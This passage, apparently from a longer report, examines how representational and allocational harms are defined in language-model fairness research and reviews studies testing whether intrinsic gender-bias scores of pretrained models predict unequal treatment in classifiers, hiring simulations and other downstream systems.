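| How soon it happens | Usually at the moment of the decision | Often slowly, as attitudes and beliefs change |
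| How to measure it | Compare the decisions for different groups | Judge the output, or study its effects on people |

The rows on timing and measurement broadly follow Packt Hub's notes on Crawford's lecture (Packt Hub is a technology publisher's site). The notes describe allocation as immediate and easy to count, and representation as diffuse and hard to formalize.

The contrast in timing has exceptions, because an insult can hurt as soon as someone reads it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) separates *instance harms*, which a single output can cause, from *distributional harms*, which appear only across many outputs. A slur is an instance harm. The paper's example of a distributional harm is "he was a doctor", a harmless sentence unless the model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves their gender open. Most skewed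 pronoun predictions are also distributional, so a tester can't identify the harm from a single prediction.

Rauh and colleagues also ask who bears the harm. It could be the person in the text, the reader, society in general, or the apparent author, for example when an email program completes a sentence in someone's name and misrepresents what they meant.

A representational harm can occur without an allocational one. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine a program that labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant gets the money but may think less of themselves because of the mistaken label.

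It is also harder to explain why representational harm is wrong. Kong (2025) argues in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* that most fairness research assumes unfair systems are wrong because they distribute benefits unequally. This explains the wrong in biased lending, but when a program portrays women as less capable than men, there is no benefit to distribute more fairly. Kong's alternative is *relational equality*, the ideal of a society whose members relate to one another as equals. A system that reinforces a ranking of social groups works against that ideal even if it denies no one a benefit. Kong adds that structural inequality is systematic and durable, which suggests that an occasional odd pronoun matters much less than a consistent pattern in a widely used product.

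Some results in pronoun tests fit neither category well. For example, the translation system mBART got the gender right more often for men than for women. Rauh and colleagues call this kind of difference in accuracy a matter of *capability fairness*. It may lead to either harm, depending on what people use the system for.

### What a "he" or "she" score could reveal

According to Packt Hub's notes, the lecture listed five types of representational harm: stereotyping, failures of recognition, denigration, under-representation and *ex-nomination*. Ex-nomination means that a dominant group goes unnamed because people treat it as the norm, as when a man is called a "doctor" and a woman a "woman doctor". Later researchers usually call denigration "demeaning" and failures of recognition "erasure".

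| Type | Example involving gender | What a "he" or "she" score could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Every engineer is "he" and every nurse is "she" | A pattern across jobs, if the tester reports the direction for each job |
| Demeaning | A text calls women stupid | Almost nothing, since neither pronoun is an insult |
| Erasure | A text treats everyone as male or female | A near-absence of "she", but not of "they" |
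| Under-representation | Few of the executives in a set of stories are women | The share of "she", once the tester has chosen a standard |
| Ex-nomination | "Doctor" for men, "woman doctor" for women | At most a hint, if the model defaults to "he" |

The score is therefore best suited to measuring under-representation and stereotypes about who does which job. A sentence-pair test such as CrowS-Pairs covers more beliefs, including some demeaning ones, but many of its items are faulty.

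A model can also misgender someone when the text gives a gender cue, for example by continuing with "he" after the text has called a plumber "she". *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which examines software that labels images, discusses a related problem, in which a system assigns people to social categories without involving them. The paper also identifies four types of representational harm and finds that they don't correspond one-to-one with existing ways of measuring fairness. A measure of stereotyping, for example, may not capture erasure.

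### Motives and measures in 146 papers

In their 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues checked whether researchers' measures matched their reasons for studying bias. They collected all 146 papers they knew of on social bias in language technology that had appeared before May 2020. They sorted the stated motives and the proposed techniques by kind of harm, and a paper could fall into several categories.

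| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

("Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behavior and language that is typical of a social group.)

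The mismatch between motive and technique is greatest for allocational harm, which 30 papers gave as a motive but only four tried to measure or reduce. Many authors justified a test of stereotypes by the effect those stereotypes might later have on a program that filters CVs, but didn't measure that effect. About 16% of the papers combined an immediate representational harm with a distant allocational one in this way. The totals for stereotyping are much closer, although one can't tell from totals whether the same papers had both the motive and the technique.

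Even papers with clear motives often didn't explain the harm. Blodgett and colleagues quote one that warns of "problematic biases in important societal contexts" but doesn't describe what those biases might do or to whom. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason for their work, and often cited concerns about accuracy instead.

Researchers used the term "racial bias" for very different situations, including sentiment scores that change with the name of the person in a sentence and toxicity detectors that rate African-American English as more offensive. The first can harm the person named in the text, while the second can harm the writer, whose post a moderator might remove.

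The survey's category of other representational harms includes language that misrepresents how social groups are distributed in the population. By that description, a model that predicts "she" for 38.5% of US managers does not misrepresent anyone, but DiFair would penalize the uneven split. Two researchers could therefore both claim to measure representational harm and disagree about the same prediction.

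The survey depends on judgments about how to sort the papers, and it predates DiFair. But tests for allocational harm were still lacking after 2020. Rauh and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks for models that generate text and found none that directly measured an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities.

### Harm as a real-world effect of an output

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, think much of the confusion comes from using "harm" for both a system's behavior and its consequences. To separate the two, they use a theory from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who divided an utterance into three parts. Take "Can you pass the salt?":

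- The *locution* is the words and their order.
- The *illocution* is the purpose of the utterance, which here is a request.
- The *perlocution* is its effect in the world, such as someone passing the salt.

Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure belong to the second part because they are things an utterance does. Representational harm belongs to the third, and occurs when an output helps entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. An allocational harm occurs when a system *enacts* such a hierarchy by distributing resources in line with it.

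Corvi and colleagues don't attribute intentions to software. They locate the meaning of an output in how a human reader interprets it.

On this account, an output that mentions a social group causes representational harm only if it also does something like assert that a social hierarchy is right, justify it or encourage people to act on it. A sentence reporting that gay people may face discrimination at work brings such a hierarchy to mind but does not entrench it.

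Their definition of stereotyping is narrower than most. The utterance must present members of a group as similar to each other and different from other people, and treat the shared trait as a mark of true membership. "Women are terrible at math" meets this definition, but "Sally is terrible at math" does not, because it describes one individual, who might simply be bad at math. The sentence about Sally does count as stereotyping in FairPrism, an earlier dataset of harmful text, though to a lesser extent.

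When a model fills in a masked pronoun to produce "The engineer said that he would be late", the sentence describes one engineer. It makes no claim about men or women, so on its own it is not an act of stereotyping. The objection is to the pattern of a model always choosing "he". Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on individual behaviors rather than distributions. They believe their framework could cover distributions if it were adapted to analyze propositions instead of utterances. One might then treat a thousand sentences with "he" as jointly conveying that engineers are men. They leave this adaptation for future work, so nobody can yet apply the framework directly to DiFair's scores.

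The account is also unclear about when the harm begins. Corvi and colleagues say that entrenchment begins when the system generates its output, but they also say that the output gets its meaning from a human reader. If a program writes a sexist sentence to a file that nobody opens, the first claim implies an immediate harm, while the second implies that the sentence doesn't yet mean anything. The second claim fits better with their central idea that harms are real-world effects.

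### Harm as a change in someone's mind

Chien and Danks argue that representational harm consists of changes in how people who encounter an output think and feel about a group, including their own, when those changes could leave someone worse off. They object that most definitions are *behaviorist*, because they list outward signs such as derogatory language or discrimination. In their view, behavior can help to diagnose the harm but does not constitute it.

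They illustrate this with a conversation about soccer. When a user asked for famous players, ChatGPT listed Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and others, all men. The answer withheld nothing from anyone, but a girl who plays soccer might conclude that people like her have little chance of recognition and stop considering soccer as a career. Another reader might come to see soccer as a male sport, and a third might be unaffected, so on this account the same output can harm one reader and not another.

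Psychologists have already developed many of the questionnaires needed for this approach. Chien and Danks suggest, for instance, a four-item scale of perceived competence, which users could complete before and after a conversation. They acknowledge that constant surveys would annoy users and bias the results. Some effects might also take years to appear, by which time it would be hard to trace them to a particular conversation. Small effects could still matter across many users. If a program makes each woman only slightly less likely to apply for a certain job, the total number of applications may fall noticeably.

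Their soccer example lists possible harms but reports no measurements of users, so it doesn't show that any of these changes occur. To test whether they do, researchers could randomly assign people to read texts with skewed or balanced pronouns and compare their beliefs afterwards.

Chien and Danks also give two reasons why a better score may not mean less harm. First, an unflattering association can be accurate and useful. A model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the current economy correctly, and removing the link could lead a bank to approve loans without the support that borrowers need. Second, a counter-stereotypical representation doesn't simply undo a stereotypical one. A story with a female criminal does not erase the belief that most criminals are men or guarantee a realistic portrayal of women who commit crimes. Swapping pronouns until a model reaches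 a 50–50 split may improve its score without changing what readers believe.

### Harm as a property of the model's probabilities

Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, define representational harm as a model's systematic association of marginalized groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. On this definition, the harm exists before anyone uses the model, and a tester can measure it from the model's probabilities alone.

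They used 6,541 sentences about 13 groups, including women, Muslims and people with physical disabilities. GPT-3, an early large language model, had written the sentences, and human annotators had rated each one's toxicity from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful). For each sentence, Hosseini and colleagues calculated the model's *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds the words easy to predict. For masked models they used a version based on pseudo-log-likelihood. They then divided by the toxicity rating:

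scaled perplexity = perplexity / toxicity

The *safety score* is the share of all possible pairs of one harmful and one benign sentence in which the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity. It ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (ideal).

Across 24 models and 13 groups, every score was below 0.5. For women, the scores ranged from 0.21 for cased BERT-large to 0.36 for DistilRoBERTa. The models therefore seem to assign a higher likelihood to harmful sentences about women than to benign ones.

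However, much of the effect probably comes from dividing by toxicity. In every family of models, the harmful sentences had a higher average log-perplexity than the benign ones, so they were slightly less likely. For the BERT models that ignore capital letters, the averages correspond to a perplexity of about 9.2 for harmful sentences and 7.2 for benign ones. If the harmful sentence has a toxicity rating of 4 and the benign one a rating of 2, dividing by toxicity gives 2.3 and 3.6, which reverses the order.

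A model with the same perplexity for every sentence would get a safety score of 0. Harmful sentences are rated 4 or 5 and benign ones 1 to 3, so a harmful sentence would always have a lower scaled value than a benign one. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model favors harmful sentences. The scores may still be useful for comparing models or groups, as long as the sentences about each group are similar.

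A better formula would not settle whether a skewed prediction is a representational harm, because a probability measures how likely a model is to produce a sentence, not what happens when someone reads it. Hosseini and colleagues partly concede this by describing representational harms as dependent on context and task, and by warning that their score may not carry over to tasks other than predicting text.

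The approach is practical, though, because a developer can test a model's probabilities before release, whereas a study of effects on readers needs people who have been exposed to the output. Rauh and colleagues keep this advantage while defining harm as an effect on people, because they treat the metric as an approximation of that harm. On this view, a skewed probability is worth finding and correcting even before it has harmed anyone.

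### One prediction in three situations

Suppose a model predicts the masked word in "The engineer said that [MASK] would be late" and gives "he" a probability of 80% and "she" 10%. The sentence has no gender cue. The table shows the three accounts applied to this prediction.

| Situation | Harm as an effect of the output | Harm as a change of mind | Harm in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester records the probabilities and nobody else sees them | Probably none | None | Already present |
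| An email program suggests "he" to writers | Possible, mainly through repetition | Depends on how readers and writers react | Present, to the same degree |
| A hiring filter uses the model's vectors | Allocational, if the filter ranks women lower | Possible if recruiters or applicants change their beliefs | Present, to the same degree |

The last column applies the general idea behind Hosseini and colleagues' definition. Their test would probably miss this prediction because it compares harmful sentences with benign ones. Annotators would be unlikely to rate a sentence about an engineer being late as toxic, whichever pronoun it contained.

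**Nobody sees the prediction.** The three accounts disagree most clearly about this case. It is hard to name anyone who is worse off because a number in a spreadsheet is 80% instead of 50%. The result may be important as a warning about what could happen later, since the same pretrained model may go into many products.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that research on algorithms often conflates harms and wrongs. Roughly, a harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong treats someone in a way that they could justly object to. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's diary wrongs the tenant, even if nothing comes of it. Someone who says a model that treats engineers as men is objectionable even if nobody ever sees its predictions may be confusing the two. One could criticize a company for carelessly building such a model without claiming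 that its unseen predictions had harmed anyone. That would be a criticism of the company's conduct, and a bias score alone would not establish it.

**The prediction becomes a writing suggestion.** A writer starts an email about an engineer named in an earlier message, and the program suggests "he". If the engineer is a woman and the writer accepts the suggestion without noticing, the email misgenders her. The writer may also be embarrassed by what looks like their own mistake. A single suggestion is enough to cause these immediate effects on particular people.

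A program that always offers its most probable word will suggest "he" every time a writer needs a pronoun for an engineer, if that is the pronoun the model favors. Over millions of emails, this might slowly lead readers to expect engineers to be men. That depends on how often writers accept the suggestion and how much pronouns in ordinary emails influence beliefs, neither of which the model's probabilities measure.

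These effects also depend on the program's design. If it suggested no pronoun until the text had established the engineer's gender, the same skewed model would cause few of them. Chien and Danks propose showing users several possible responses. An email program could offer "he", "she" and "they" together.

Suppose an encoder is built into a hiring filter that ranks CVs and never outputs a pronoun. If the filter ranks women below equally qualified men and the women miss out on interviews as a result, the harm is allocational. It occurs whether or not the applicants know about the model's prediction or feel anything about it. Corvi and colleagues note that the effect of such a gatekeeping system may come later and may depend on a human reviewer, who could correct or uphold the ranking.

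A representational harm can occur alongside the allocational one. Recruiters who repeatedly see men at the top of the list may come to believe that men make better engineers, and a rejected applicant who learns of a low score may lose confidence. But neither harm follows from the 80% figure, because the filter may use other information in the vectors, and its training on past hiring decisions may strengthen or weaken the skew. Existing comparisons give mixed results on whether bias scores predict unequal treatment in a finished system.

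On balance, it is more accurate to call a skewed probability a possible cause of harm than a harm in itself. Calling the skew itself a harm makes measurement easy, but it treats all three situations as the same even though they affect people quite differently. Reserving the word "harm" for effects on people does not make representational harm less serious than allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as harmful in its own right, without relying on hypothetical job losses to justify studying it.

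### What a bias statement should contain

Blodgett and colleagues also recommend that researchers explain why the behavior they call bias is harmful, in what ways and to whom, and that they be open about the moral reasoning behind this. Such an explanation is often called a *bias statement*. For the engineer example, a researcher would need a different statement for each product:

| | Writing suggestions | Hiring filter |
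|---|---|---|
| Which behavior | The program usually suggests "he" for engineers whose gender the text leaves open | The filter ranks women below equally qualified men |
| Whom it harms | Engineers who are not men, and writers who accept a wrong suggestion | Women who apply for the job |
| How | Emails misgender people, and readers may come to expect engineers to be men | The women get fewer interviews |
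| Why it is wrong | It treats men as the normal engineers and others as exceptions | It withholds an opportunity for a reason unrelated to the job |
| What to measure | Suggestions, how often writers accept them, and readers' beliefs | Rankings of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender |

The first four rows follow from Blodgett and colleagues' recommendation. The last reflects Rauh and colleagues' question to benchmark designers about which measurements best approximate the harm. Asking this question helps to catch the mismatches that the survey found. A score for masked pronouns is relevant to the first column because it helps to predict which word the program will suggest, but it does not measure readers' beliefs. For the second column, the score is at most a reason to test the filter.

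A statement should also name the standard behind words such as "skewed" or "neutral". Crawford asked in the 2017 lecture "whose idea of neutrality is at work" when developers adjust a system to make it neutral. For example, whether the first column describes a fault can depend on whether the standard is an even split or the makeup of the workforce. If the statement names the standard and explains why it was chosen, critics can dispute that choice instead of arguing about the score.

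## Do bias scores predict unequal treatment in use?

Zakizadeh and colleagues warn in the DiFair paper, as many other researchers do, that bias in a pretrained model can spread to systems built on it and cause allocational harm. For that to happen, the model's bias has to make a system treat women and men unequally, and someone has to use that system to make decisions. Researchers have often tested whether bias scores predict unequal treatment by these systems, with mixed results, but they have paid much less attention to the decisions people make with them.

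### How Bias in Bios measures a gap

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, each of which opened by naming the person's occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict from the rest which of 28 occupations the person had. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

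Their main measure is the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognizes as having it. The gender gap for an occupation is the difference between two such rates:

gap = (share of women recognized) − (share of men recognized)

In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. One classifier recognized 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 points. For 1,000 surgeons, this works out roughly as follows:

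| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 146 | 854 |
| Recognized as surgeons | 80 | 606 |
| Missed | 66 | 248 |

Women make up only 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier correctly identifies, so a recruiter who relied on its labels would see a profession even more male than the one in the data. Across the 28 occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifier tended to be at recognizing them compared with men (a correlation of 0.85). Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies lowered the correlation only to 0.74. A separate classifier could still guess gender correctly from the remaining words in up to 68% of the edited biographies.

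The classifier in the surgeon example used no pretrained model. It recorded only which words each biography contained and learned everything else from the training biographies. A gap in a classifier built on BERT therefore does not by itself show that BERT's pretraining caused the gap. Part of the gap may also reflect real differences between the biographies, for example if male and female surgeons tend to have different specialties. But when De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped only the gendered words, this classifier's prediction changed for 5.5% of the biographies.

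### Do models with worse scores produce less fair systems?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used word2vec and fastText, older methods that give each word the same vector in every sentence. They measured intrinsic bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. They made the vectors more biased in some runs and less biased in others, trained a new system on each set of vectors, and checked whether the system's gender gap also changed.

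Bias scores were most clearly related to unequal treatment in the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, where word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation and fastText no significant one. There was no overall relationship in detecting English hate speech against women and men. For one measure, the correlation was positive after changes to the finished vectors and negative after changes to the training text. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

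One possible reason is that the two measures covered different things, since associations between men and careers have little to do with hate speech. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even where the correlation was strong, an intrinsic score of 0, which indicates no bias, went with a difference of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

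Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, made the comparison with 19 newer models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. The table shows the correlations they found for gender, which would be close to 1 if the measures agreed. CEAT is a version of the word association test for vectors that change with the sentence, and ILPS is the score that Kurita and colleagues developed.

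| Where they measured bias in use | CEAT | ILPS | CEAT with words about toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

StereoSet was no better a predictor, with scores that correlated at −0.32 with stereotypes in generated text. The last column shows the correlations after Cao and colleagues matched the intrinsic measure more closely to toxicity. One rose to 0.91, but the two for detection stayed low.

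These figures are imprecise: with 19 models, a 95% interval around −0.12 runs from about −0.54 to 0.35, and the rows on generated text use at most 12 models. Cao and colleagues also compared how much the scores varied between groups, which leaves out the direction of the bias, so a model that favored men and one that favored women could get the same result. The study is therefore better evidence that the usual scores are unreliable predictors of unequal treatment than that they are unrelated to it.

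*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) is more favorable to intrinsic measures. After fine-tuning five popular models on Bias in Bios, it found strong correlations between the results and some intrinsic measures, including a variant of the word association test, but weaker ones with CrowS-Pairs. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

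### A strong correlation that depends on the data

Orgad and colleagues report some of the strongest agreement between bias scores and unequal treatment in use. Their intrinsic measure was compression, which is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily. In a RoBERTa system that works out who a pronoun refers to, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

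The correlation came largely from one difference in training. Systems trained with gender-swapped copies of the text had compressions of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.4 points, while those trained without the copies had compressions of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7 points. The swapped copies may have lowered both numbers independently, so the correlation doesn't show that gender information in the encoder caused the gap.

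For Bias in Bios, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in how closely the classifier's gaps followed the share of women in each occupation. The averages for the four kinds of training data show why:

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression of gender | Correlation of the gap with the share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 |
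| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 |

Removing gendered words greatly reduced the gender information in the network but hardly changed unequal treatment. Dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men had the opposite effect. After Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer on the original biographies, the relationship between compression and unequal treatment became stronger (30%). This supports their view that compression indicates how easily bias can return.

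Orgad and colleagues also measured compression after fine-tuning, on data from the same task. This differs from scoring a pretrained model before anyone has decided how to use it. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but measured compression on WinoBias sentences, the relationship disappeared (compression accounted for 2.5% of the variation).

Together, these studies suggest that an intrinsic measure predicts unfairness best when it closely resembles the final task. That limits its usefulness, because a tester who has the task's data can usually test the finished system directly.

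### Does debiasing the pretrained model help?

A correlation across models can be weak even if bias carries over, because the models differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to debias one model and check whether the systems built on it become fairer. Van der Wal and colleagues did this with their small LSTM and report that changing the gender bias in its input vectors changed bias downstream, which is evidence of a causal link in that model.

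The results for BERT are less encouraging. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three debiasing methods to the larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, then fine-tuned the models on Bias in Bios and on a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. None of the methods, used alone, consistently changed the bias of the resulting classifiers. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining them with changes to the fine-tuning data, such as removing or swapping gendered words.

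They also found that the debiasing was less effective than some test scores suggested. One method greatly improved BERT's score on a word association test but worsened its score on a test based on word probabilities, while another method did the reverse. To check what bias remained, they trained a probe to separate the vectors of words such as "she" and "he", then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer". The debiased models still contained significant gender information. If a method improves a test score without removing the underlying bias, there is little reason to expect it to make classifiers fairer.

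The best recent evidence in favor of debiasing comes from decoders. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three large language models to give more equal probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" They then fine-tuned the models to make predictions from personal records that included each person's sex. The table shows results before and after debiasing. The first column of results is the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, and the others are differences between women and men in how often the model predicted "yes".

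| Model | Probability gap in the questions | Income above $50,000 | Employment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

Counting two further measures of fairness, 23 of the 27 comparisons improved, and accuracy did not change significantly. This is good evidence that debiasing can carry over. But the effect was often small. Debiasing removed 85% to 93% of the gap in the questions and only 2% to 3% of the gap in predicted income. In Llama's credit predictions, the gap more than doubled. (Some of the income gap would remain in any accurate model, because men in the data earn more.)

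*Bias after Prompting* (2025) also reports that bias in pretrained language models can carry over, in this case when users adapt a model with written instructions. It used the same measure for the pretrained model and the task, which rules out mismatched measures, one of the main explanations for the earlier conflicting results. Neither study shows that bias carries over when a masked model is fine-tuned.

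### Where the classifier gets its bias

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, which may explain why debiasing a model beforehand has so little effect. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa to predict occupations from Bias in Bios. Gender became much harder to extract from all three models, especially from the final layers, where it had been easiest. In many cases, compression, their measure of how easily gender can be extracted, fell below that of a network fine-tuned the same way from random weights.

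They conclude that fine-tuning shifts the network towards features useful for the task. They also suggest that much of the bias in a fine-tuned system may come from the classifier added on top, not from the encoder. They did not test this by measuring how the classifiers treated women and men.

Orgad and colleagues' results support part of the suggestion. In their experiment with an unchanged RoBERTa, the data used to train the final layer had a large effect on the gaps. But their compression figures show that plenty of gender information can remain after fine-tuning. RoBERTa's compression fell from 10.12 to 4.12, which is equivalent to a probe that always gives the right gender a probability of 93% before fine-tuning and 85% after. The added classifier can use whatever information is left, and it can respond to gender only if the encoder's vectors reflect it in some way, so it is too simple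 to locate the bias in the classifier alone.

A study of film reviews points more strongly to the pretrained model. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, fine-tuned seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT families to classify reviews as positive or negative. They made male and female versions of each test review by changing words such as "actor" and "actress", and subtracted one rating from the other. An unbiased classifier should rate both versions equally, since they express the same opinion of the film.

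Of the 63 classifiers, 57 showed a statistically significant difference in ratings between the male and female versions of the reviews. The male versions got better ratings from 41 classifiers and the female versions from 16. These differences may still be small, because a test with 25,000 pairs of reviews can detect very small ones. These mixed results show that a model's tendency to predict "he" is a poor guide to whether it will rate texts about men more favorably.

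To find the source of the bias, Jentzsch and Turan removed gendered words from the fine-tuning reviews, or balanced them by adding copies with the gendered words swapped. Neither change had much effect overall, so they attribute most of the bias to the pretrained models. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because other words in the reviews can still be associated with gender.

An experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues may help to reconcile these results. They trained a classifier on biographies without gendered words, then tested it on biographies that contained "she". The classifier still gave "she" a lot of weight. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let the classifier apply to "she" what it had learned about related words. Pretraining can therefore supply the link between "she" and words such as "husband", while the task's data determine which occupations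 the classifier connects with them. If so, debiasing only the encoder or only the task data may leave much of the problem in place.

### A classifier's score is not a decision

A female surgeon whom a classifier labels as a physician might lose an opportunity if a recruiter contacted only the people labeled as surgeons, but not if the recruiter read every biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore describe the allocational harms as potential.

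*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) makes this point about the field in general. It notes that the four papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey that presented a technique for allocational harm all studied occupation classification, which itself differs from how employers allocate jobs.

Cyberey and colleagues therefore simulated the selection of job candidates. Ten large language models scored candidates on whether they suited a job, and the highest-scoring candidates got the limited places. Each pool had eight candidates, a woman and a man from each of four racial or ethnic groups, with names that signaled their group. The researchers checked whether common bias measures predicted who was not selected.

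The difference between two groups' average scores, a very common measure, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in their selection rates. In an invented example of how this can happen, one woman and one man compete for each of five jobs, and whoever has the higher score gets the job.

| Job | Woman's score | Man's score | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0.80 | 0.81 | The man |
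| 5 | 0.44 | 0.40 | The woman |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.728 | Men get 4 of 5 |

The averages are identical, so the usual measure would show no bias, yet men get 80% of the jobs. When only one person can be hired, a difference of 0.01 is enough to decide who gets the job.

Cyberey and colleagues recommend the *rank-biserial correlation* instead. It compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, and subtracts the share of comparisons that one group loses from the share it wins. In the example, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in favor of men. In the simulated hiring, it correlated at 0.86 with the difference in selection rates. Part of this correlation is built in, because the measure and the selection both depend on the order of the candidates. That shared dependence is also the reason to use the measure when an employer will choose from the top of a list.

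In a second task, grading essays by native and non-native speakers of English, average bias scores correlated strongly with the selection gap (0.89). Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the averages worked better there because the bias scores were more evenly balanced than in the hiring task, where they were lopsided and had extreme outliers.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested whether a model's associations affect its judgments of candidates, but for social class instead of gender. It gave eight recent chat models Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When asked to guess a person's background from the surname alone, seven of the eight significantly associated the elite names with high status. For most models, the surname made almost no difference when they evaluated otherwise identical profiles for jobs, university places, fellowships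 and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a difference of 62 percentage points, but there was essentially no difference in its evaluations.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and evaluation was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study shows more clearly that a model can make a strong association and still not apply it in its evaluations, at least when a profile provides better evidence. But the study measured average differences in scores, which can miss differences in who gets selected. It also tested chat models, not masked ones.

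Even a simulated selection doesn't show whether recruiters would follow the ranking or who would apply. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write job advertisements and counted words that earlier research had linked to one gender. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 127 of the least biased real advertisements lowered the bias score by 42%. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that applicants' gender would be a more accurate measure, but collecting it could mean advertising jobs that don't exist. Their experiment therefore shows that the wording improved, but not that more women would apply.

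### If the score predicts nothing downstream

Defenders of intrinsic tests can reply that the tests were never meant only to predict allocational harm. Borchers and colleagues argue that linking jobs with a gender is a representational harm in itself, because it perpetuates the idea of gendered roles and reinforces stereotypes, such as the belief that women are more caring. By this argument, a writing program that keeps describing nurses as women does harm even if a CV filter built on the same model treats applicants fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using intrinsic measures to judge whether a model is biased, but consider them useful for studying bias in the texts that people write.

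The reply is sound, but it supports a different claim from the one in the DiFair paper. Anyone who relies on it can no longer cite unfair hiring as the reason to worry about a bias score. It also gives little reason to test an encoder inside a CV search, because users of the search never see the encoder's pronoun predictions.
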